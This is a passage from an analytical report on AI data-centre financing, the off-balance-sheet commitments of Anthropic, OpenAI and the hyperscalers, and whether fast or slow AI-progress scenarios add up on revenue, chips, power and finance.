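Meta is using separate companies to build data centres in Louisiana and Texas at an expected cost of $41 billion. It will invest 20%, or $8.2 billion, and outsiders will supply the other $32.8 billion. Meta will start paying rent in 2028 and 2029, and the arrangement spreads its payments over many years.

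The AI labs have no investment-grade rating, so their lenders want extra protection. The investment firms Apollo and Blackstone arranged the loan for Anthropic's leased Google chips, according to Augment Pulse. If Anthropic stopped paying, the lenders could sell the chips, and Broadcom's guarantee would cover most of any remaining loss.

This protects lenders well if Anthropic fails while other labs are thriving, because someone else will want the chips. It protects them less well if demand for AI falls everywhere, because the chips would lose much of their value just as Broadcom was losing sales and had to pay on its guarantees.

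Banks are also trying to pass on some of their risk. HSBC has discussed paying investors to absorb the first losses on more than $1 billion of loans for data centres and other AI infrastructure, according to 信報's *AI融資丨滙控傳通過SRT交易對沖數據中心貸款風險*. The deal would let HSBC lend more, but someone would still bear the loss if borrowers didn't repay.

### The $3.1 trillion outside the balance sheets

Morgan Stanley calculates that Nvidia, Broadcom and the hyperscalers have disclosed more than $3.1 trillion of commitments and guarantees that don't yet appear as debts on their balance sheets. About $1.1 trillion is rent on leases that haven't started, $1.7 trillion is for purchases, and the remaining $300 billion or so is guarantees and other support.

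| Company | Rent on leases that haven't started ($ billion) |
|---|---:|
| Microsoft | 329 |
| Meta | 279 |
| Oracle | 261 |
| Amazon | 137 |
| Alphabet | 85 |

Adding the $3.1 trillion to forecast capex would count a lot of spending twice. When Alphabet promises to buy $10 billion of servers, the $10 billion counts as a purchase commitment until delivery, then as capex. Some rent on leases, however, never appears as capex. If the $1.1 trillion of rent falls due evenly over 15 years, it will cost about $73 billion a year, or 7% of the operating cash flow that Morgan Stanley expects in 2027.

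The total is growing quickly. Alphabet's purchase commitments were $707 billion in Morgan Stanley's count and had reached $924 billion by the end of September, according to Fitzgerald. Mark Habib of S&P says hyperscalers may also have effectively guaranteed the debts of data-centre builders and smaller AI companies without disclosing it, according to 财联社's *标普：科技巨头，还有大量未披露AI负债* (2026). The $3.1 trillion total may therefore be too low, but nobody can say by how much.

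### Can the labs pay?

Anthropic and OpenAI both plan to spend far more on computing than their current revenue could cover, but Anthropic has found it much easier to raise money.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---:|---:|
| Computing and related costs through 2030 ($ billion) | 452, under contract from October 2026 | 856, planned from January 2026 |
| Third-quarter revenue times four ($ billion) | 68 | 40 |
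| Latest fundraising ($ billion) | about 100 | 20 (sought) |

Anthropic's total commitments had risen to $900.9 billion by November, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). They include rent for Anthropic Direct, a project in which partners build data centres for Anthropic's own use. Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026) puts the rent at $125.2 billion over five years.

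By a rough calculation, Anthropic has to grow to pay the $452 billion that falls due by the end of 2030. Its revenue in the third quarter was $17.0 billion, and its costs other than computing were about $7.7 billion. If neither changed, it would have about $158 billion left for computing over the next 17 quarters. It also had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and Blakeley puts the proceeds of its November share sale at $100 billion. These add up to $405 billion, which is $47 billion too little.

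Anthropic would close the gap if its revenue averaged about $79 billion a year, and its run rate was already about $80 billion at the end of October. It therefore doesn't need anything like Goldman's forecast of $685 billion in 2030 to pay these bills. The calculation is optimistic in some ways, since Anthropic would have to repay any credit it used and may need computing that it hasn't yet ordered. It would also reach 2031 with little cash and another $449 billion of commitments. But Forlini lists up to $77 billion of possible extra financing from three suppliers, Broadcom, Google and Amazon.

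Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the company plans for growth lower than in about 90% of the scenarios it considers. The result above is consistent with that, at least through 2030. The main danger is that customers leave while the computing bills continue, as Kahn (2026) warns in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*.

OpenAI depends much more on investors. Its projected cash shortfall of $278 billion by 2030 assumes it meets revenue targets that it is already starting to miss. Blakeley reports that OpenAI had hoped to raise about $30 billion by going public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, but is now struggling to raise $20 billion privately at $1.25 trillion. The $20 billion would cover less than six months of operating losses at the third-quarter rate. OpenAI also has money from earlier fundraising, but it will need many more investors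 or much lower costs.

Anthropic's share sale suggests that investors still have money for AI companies but have become choosier, although Blakeley argued only weeks later that there isn't much left. Investors may still refuse to fund OpenAI's whole plan, and its suppliers would then have to find other customers for the capacity.

### If the spending falls

Housing investment fell from 6.2% of US GDP in early 2006 to 3.0% at the end of 2008. Slok blames this fall for the severity of the 2007–09 recession and warns that AI investment could fall about as fast as it rose.

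Suppose American AI investment reaches Goldman's 2.5% of GDP in 2027 and then halves over two years. Spending would fall by 1.25% of GDP, compared with 3.2% for housing. If half of that spending would have gone on imported equipment, the direct loss to American production would be about 0.6% of GDP, and producers in places such as Taiwan and South Korea would bear the rest. Data-centre construction would still go from adding to American growth to reducing it.

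The financial losses could make the recession worse. S&P warns that one company's default could spread to others that had lent it money, guaranteed its assets or were waiting for it to pay. Oracle would be more exposed than Microsoft or Alphabet, which have large profits from other businesses. Large technology companies make up about a third of the S&P 500's value, so a fall in their shares would reduce many households' savings and probably their spending.

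Existing contracts would slow the fall in investment. Alphabet couldn't immediately cancel $924 billion of purchase commitments, so it might keep buying equipment long after it stopped wanting more. That would reduce the initial harm to suppliers and GDP, but Alphabet's shareholders would pay for more unwanted data centres.

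## Do scenarios of very fast or very slow AI progress pass the same tests?

The best-known forecasts of very fast AI progress have so far been roughly right about chips and too low about spending. Their figures for later years add up only if AI makes the world economy grow much faster, and soon enough to pay for the next round of data centres. Under forecasts of very slow progress, AI would be worth too little to justify what companies already plan to spend.

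### What two fast scenarios assumed

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, a chapter of his essay *Situational Awareness*. He extended recent trends to 2030, when a single cluster of AI training chips would cost over $1 trillion. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) estimates the resources this scenario would require.

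The table gives chip counts in H100-equivalents, each with the computing power of one Nvidia H100. It also converts Aschenbrenner's power figures, which he gave as a share of US electricity production, to gigawatts.

| Forecast | Year | AI investment ($ billion) | New chips (million H100-equivalents) | Power for the new chips (GW) | Leading company's revenue ($ billion) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
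| Aschenbrenner | 2024 | 150 | 5–10 | 5–10 | – |
| | 2026 | 500 | tens | 24 | 100 (run rate, mid-year) |
| | 2028 | 2,000 | about 100 | 97 | – |
| | 2030 | 8,000 | many hundreds | 485 | – |
| *AI 2027* | 2025 | 400 | 11 | 6 | 14 |
| | 2026 | 600 | 25 | 14 | 45 |
| | 2027 | 1,000 | 60 | 33 | 140 |
| **Latest estimates** | **2026** | **1,000** | **about 25** | **23–33** | **52 (run rate 80 in October)** |

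The last row uses Goldman's estimate of worldwide AI investment and its revenue forecast for Anthropic. The chip figure is a rougher estimate. Epoch AI had counted over 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). The world's stock tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, so about 10 million of those were added that year. If annual additions grow 2.5-fold, 25 million will be added in 2026.

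Companies invested twice as much in 2026 as Aschenbrenner predicted but got only about as many chips as Dean predicted. Each H100-equivalent therefore cost about $40,000, compared with $24,000 on Dean's figures. Some of the money paid for buildings that won't hold chips until 2027, which exaggerates the difference. Dean's power figure is too low mainly because he assumed that an H100-equivalent would need about 700 watts including cooling, which is what an H100 is rated to draw by itself.

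Spending is also on course to exceed other forecasts that were meant to be extreme. In the most aggressive scenario in CSIS's *The AI Power Surge*, a think-tank study of American data centres, companies spent a total of $2.35 trillion by 2030. Goldman expects six companies to spend $1.73 trillion worldwide in 2026 and 2027 alone.

Aschenbrenner's revenue forecast was only a little too early. He expected a company such as Google or Microsoft to reach a $100 billion run rate from AI by mid-2026. He assumed a run rate of $10 billion in early 2025 that doubled every six months, but growing tenfold at that pace takes 20 months, which would be autumn 2026. In the spring, *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* judged revenue to be well behind the forecast, with Anthropic's run rate at $19 billion to $20 billion. By the end of October, it had reached about $80 billion. Dean had expected the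 leading company to reach $50 billion by the end of the year, and Anthropic passed that around midyear.

AI's capabilities have fallen further behind the AI 2027 scenario than its resources have. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put overall progress at about 65% of the predicted pace, even though revenue was slightly ahead and computing power was mostly on schedule. The largest shortfall was in how much AI speeds up AI research. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised that estimate of overall pace to 70–90%. At 75% of the predicted pace, AI good enough to replace a lab's human programmers would arrive in mid-2027. An adding-up check can't test that prediction, because it covers only the resources AI companies need, not what the resulting AI can do.

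Most of Dean's figures for 2027 still look achievable. If chip output follows its recent trend, it will be about 62 million H100-equivalents. Goldman expects Anthropic to earn $136 billion that year, and OpenAI expects its data-centre capacity to reach the "low double-digit" gigawatts, compared with the 10 GW Dean projected for the leading company. Electricity is less certain. Dean expected the world's AI chips to need 62 GW by the end of 2027, but at recent growth rates they will need 94 to 122 GW.

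The revised forecast is harder to reconcile with the labs' contracts. Lifland and his colleagues now forecast that the leading company's revenue will grow five- to sevenfold a year. At that rate, Anthropic's revenue would rise from $80 billion to between $400 billion and $560 billion in one year. If it still earned $1.70 per dollar of computing, as it did in the third quarter, it would need $235 billion to $330 billion of computing a year. Its contracts provide $452 billion of computing in total through 2030. Anthropic would have to buy much more computing very soon or earn far more from each dollar of it.

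### The trillion-dollar cluster in 2030

Aschenbrenner's cluster would contain 100 million H100-equivalents, use 100 GW and cost just over $1 trillion. He underestimated the cost of a gigawatt and overestimated how many gigawatts the cluster would need, and the two errors roughly cancel. At Goldman's $42 billion per gigawatt, 100 GW would cost $4.2 trillion. His 100 GW figure assumes that each H100-equivalent will always need a kilowatt. If chips get 40% more efficient every year, the cluster would need 24 to 34 GW in 2030 and cost $1.0 trillion to $1.4 trillion at Goldman's price.

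The same correction makes his industry-wide forecast more plausible. The chips made in 2030 would need 116 to 167 GW instead of 485 GW. To make them, manufacturers would have to slightly more than double their output of computing power every year, which is slower than their recent growth.

Paying for them would be much harder. If spending doubled every year from $500 billion in 2026 to $8 trillion in 2030, it would total $15.5 trillion. Goldman's method, converted to end customers' payments, requires $2.40 of revenue for each dollar of equipment, or 48 cents a year for five years. Customers would therefore have to pay about $7.4 trillion in 2030, more than twice what Bain expects in 2031 from all the AI products and markets it can name.

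Aschenbrenner answers that AI could do the work of office employees, who earn tens of trillions of dollars a year. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) puts the earnings of all the world's workers at about $50 trillion a year. If AI companies charged 30% of a worker's wage for the same work, AI would have to do about half of all paid work to bring in $7.4 trillion.

### When AI makes the economy grow

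Most of the checks so far treat the size of the economy as nearly fixed, which would be a serious mistake if AI could do half of all paid work. World GDP is about $120 trillion. After four years it would be $135 trillion if it grew 3% a year, but $249 trillion if it grew 20% a year. The $6 trillion a year that Bain says AI companies need would be 4.4% of GDP in the slower case and 2.4% in the faster one.

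The supply of capital would grow too. In *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI*, Heninger (2025) extrapolated the growth in the money raised by OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. On that trend, the three companies would have raised about $860 trillion by July 2033, more than the total world wealth of about $500 trillion. He concluded that the trend could continue only if AI created most of the wealth.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is an economic model of this process. It works as a loop:

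1. The economy spends part of its output on chips and on research that makes chips and software more efficient.
2. More computing power lets AI do a larger share of the tasks that people do now.
3. AI systems work alongside people and ordinary machines, so the economy produces more.
4. Some of the extra output pays for more chips and research.

The second step is the most important. In the technical paper, *GATE* (2025), AI starts automating more tasks once the computing power used to train it reaches a certain level, and it can do every task once that computing power reaches a higher level. Between the two levels, each tenfold increase in computing power automates the same additional share of tasks. If the higher level were 100,000 times the lower one, and AI had automated no tasks at the lower level, each tenfold increase would automate another 20% of tasks.

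The tasks that AI can't yet do limit the gains from automating the rest. Even so, with the model's standard settings, the economy can grow by more than 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks. Growth above 30% a year requires AI to do roughly 50% to 70% of tasks.

The model calculates the investment path that would give people the most valuable consumption over time. For 2025, this meant spending $25 trillion on AI, or 24% of world output. The figure is this high because automating all work would be worth a large part of the $50 trillion that workers earn each year. If spending $25 trillion made full automation arrive a year sooner, it could pay for itself.

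Actual AI investment in 2026 is about 0.9% of world GDP. Potlogea and Ho, who worked on GATE, tried to explain the gap. Companies keep only some of the benefits of their research, but allowing for this hardly changed the result for 2025. When they also assumed that investors saw a 50% chance of AI never automating more than 30% of tasks, the model's investment fell to about 15% of world output, still many times the real figure. They think the results are some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but accept that the model may be missing something important.

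GATE almost certainly leaves out some limits on how fast industry can expand. At $42 billion per gigawatt, even half of $25 trillion would buy about 300 GW of data centres, while the chips made in 2025 could fill only 13 to 19 GW. GATE makes rapid expansion more expensive, but evidently not by enough. Potlogea and Ho themselves call its forecast of 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. GATE is therefore good evidence that GDP isn't a fixed limit on AI revenue, but it isn't a reliable guide to how much anyone could usefully spend this year.

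### Paying for chips before they earn anything

The model also assumes that a single planner runs the economy and can cut everyone's consumption today to pay for chips that will be useful in five years. Real companies depend on investors for that money, and investors may not believe that the extra output will ever arrive.

The faster spending grows, the more outside money companies need, even if every data centre is profitable. Suppose a data centre costs $42 billion per gigawatt and earns money for five years, starting the year after its owner pays for it. The table shows how much of this year's spending the owner could cover with cash from data centres built in the previous five years, after running costs.

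| Yearly revenue per GW | Spending grows 14% a year | Spending doubles every year |
|---|---:|---:|
| $11.6 billion (Goldman's 15% target) | 88% | 25% |
| $22.9 billion (Morgan Stanley's rental model) | 180% | 51% |
| $50 billion (Google's deal with SpaceX) | 402% | 113% |

At Goldman's target, Aschenbrenner's $8 trillion of spending in 2030 would require about $6 trillion from elsewhere that year, compared with perhaps $250 billion to $350 billion for the hyperscalers in 2027. At the rent Google pays SpaceX, the industry could double its spending every year without borrowing, but that rent reflects scarcity and would probably fall sharply if capacity doubled every year.

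Aschenbrenner points out that countries have borrowed on this scale before, with Britain and Japan each borrowing more than a year's GDP during the Second World War. But those borrowers were governments, which could raise taxes to repay the debt. His comparison is therefore better evidence that a government could afford such a project than that private investors would lend $6 trillion in a year.

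Borrowing against future growth can't speed up everything either. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* reports waits of up to six years for large gas turbines, so one ordered today might not arrive until 2032. The paper credits Aschenbrenner with recognising early that power would limit AI, but he expected gas plants to take only about two years to build and 100 GW of them to cost about $100 billion. At the price NextEra's chief executive gave, 100 GW would cost $240 billion.

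The extra output could still come, even though growth is slow today. The Federal Reserve (2026) notes that when a technology has uses throughout the economy, heavy investment typically comes before measurable productivity gains. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) estimate that if technology companies' spending plans are rational, the companies must expect productivity in the AI sector to rise about 2.7-fold.

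In the most moderate scenario in Windfall Trust's *Brief #13*, AI grows from roughly 3% of US GDP to 8%, and GDP in 2030 is about 5 percentage points higher than it would otherwise be. Further productivity booms could raise that gain to 58 points. These results show how much growth would justify the spending, so they can't be used as evidence that it is justified.

### If AI adds only 1% to GDP

In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise US GDP by 1.1% to 1.6% over ten years, because companies could profitably automate only about 5% of tasks, as *AI Capex Arms Race* reports. Applying the same percentages to the whole world gives a gain of $1.3 trillion to $1.9 trillion a year by 2034, which is generous because poorer countries will probably adopt AI more slowly.

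If AI sellers kept a tenth of that gain and customers kept the rest, as in Epoch AI's example, sellers would earn $130 billion to $190 billion a year. Customers already pay about that much, eight years sooner than this scenario implies.

*The biggest bet in history* estimates that the AI equipment bought from 2024 through 2027 has to earn about $667 billion a year before depreciation. This assumes investors want a 15% return and equipment loses a quarter of its value each year. With an 8% return and slower depreciation, the figure is $480 billion to $500 billion.

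If the gain Acemoglu estimates builds up evenly from 2024, it will be worth $530 billion to $770 billion in 2028. The $667 billion needed for the equipment would be 87% to 126% of that. On the easier terms, the share would still be 62% to 95%, which would leave customers little reason to buy AI.

However, AI revenue can be larger than the productivity gain. Economists measure productivity by comparing output with everything used to produce it, including chips, so the gain is what remains after paying for the AI. Suppose the 5% of tasks account for 5% of the world's pay, or $2.5 trillion. If companies automated all of them and paid AI sellers 30% of the human cost, AI revenue would be $750 billion a year. That might barely pay for the equipment bought through 2027 if running costs were low. It falls far short of the $1.9 trillion that data-centre owners would eventually need if spending continued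 at the rate Goldman expects for 2028 through 2030.

The estimate is probably too low. The share of tasks worth automating depends on what AI costs and what it can do, and both have changed a lot since 2024. Lifland and Kokotajlo think AI already makes programmers at leading AI companies about twice as fast at coding, although one trial found a speedup of only 4% to 20%. Software engineers worldwide earn about $3 trillion a year, by Root Logic's figures. If AI halved the time all their work takes, it would save $1.5 trillion a year, or 1.25% of world GDP, in this one occupation. The actual saving is probably smaller, because engineers do more than write code and most work at companies that use AI less than the leading labs do.

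Still, the spending plans would be hard to justify even if the gain were three times Acemoglu's estimate. The gain in 2034 would then be $4.0 trillion to $5.8 trillion, and data-centre owners alone would need a third to a half of it.

### If spending slows, so does progress

Companies wouldn't keep spending for ten years if AI turned out to be worth so little. Spending less would reduce their losses but also slow the development of better models.

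*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates this effect using time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. The paper assumes that time horizons will keep growing in the same proportion to computing power as before. For example, if both have been quadrupling every year and computing power then only doubles each year, time horizons will also only double. Reaching tasks 16 times as long would then take four years instead of two.

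The forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections from 2025, in which growth in computing slows around 2028. The slowdown affects highly reliable AI more, because a model's time horizon is shorter if it has to succeed 80% of the time instead of 50%, and so has further to grow when the slowdown begins.

The AI Futures Project made a similar adjustment in February 2026. At 65% of the original pace, AI would go from automating all coding to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in training compute and researcher numbers moved this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The delay is fairly small partly because, in the group's model, AI increasingly does the research. If AI needs many large experiments to make discoveries, a chip shortage would cause a longer delay.

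Slower progress would also reduce revenue growth. Lifland and his colleagues found that the leading company's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks. The index is rising by about 15 points a year. At half that pace, revenue would grow about 3.2-fold a year instead of tenfold.

This is still much faster than the 1.9-fold yearly growth that Goldman's forecast for Anthropic requires, so progress could slow considerably and the forecast could still hold. But the relationship comes from years when few companies had bought much AI, and it will probably weaken as AI companies run out of customers who have yet to spend much. Lifland and his colleagues already expect revenue to grow more slowly than before.

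### Which scenarios pass?

"Undetermined" means the result depends on a forecast that could reasonably go either way. The moderate-boom scenario combines Wachter and Wachter's most moderate case with Goldman's forecast of spending of $1.38 trillion a year from 2028 through 2030.

| Scenario | Revenue | Chips | Power | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*'s resources through 2027 | Pass: Anthropic is close to the assumed path | Pass: recent growth is just enough | Undetermined: chips will need 94–122 GW, not 62 GW | Pass: investment reached the 2027 figure a year early |
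| Aschenbrenner's path to 2030 | Undetermined: needs $7.4 trillion a year, so AI must do a large share of paid work | Undetermined: output must double every year | Undetermined: fits SemiAnalysis's forecast but not BloombergNEF's | Fail: needs about $6 trillion of outside money in 2030 unless rents stay very high |
| GATE's standard settings | Undetermined: depends on how soon AI can automate most work | Fail: needs many times the chips made in 2025 | Fail: no grid could connect 300 GW in a year | Fail: needs 24% of world output at once |
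| Moderate boom | Undetermined: 8% of US GDP is $2.6 trillion, and customers worldwide must pay $3.3 trillion | Pass: needs about 33 GW a year, near 2026 output | Pass, with delays | Undetermined: cash flow must rise by about half from 2027 to 2029 |
| Acemoglu's estimate, with spending as planned | Fail: even automating all the tasks he counts brings in too little | Pass | Pass, with delays | Fail after 2027: lenders would have little chance of repayment from AI revenue |
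| Acemoglu's estimate, with deep spending cuts after 2027 | Undetermined: could pay for existing equipment only if sellers keep most of the gain | Pass: there would be a surplus | Pass | Undetermined: Alphabet could absorb the losses, but OpenAI probably couldn't |
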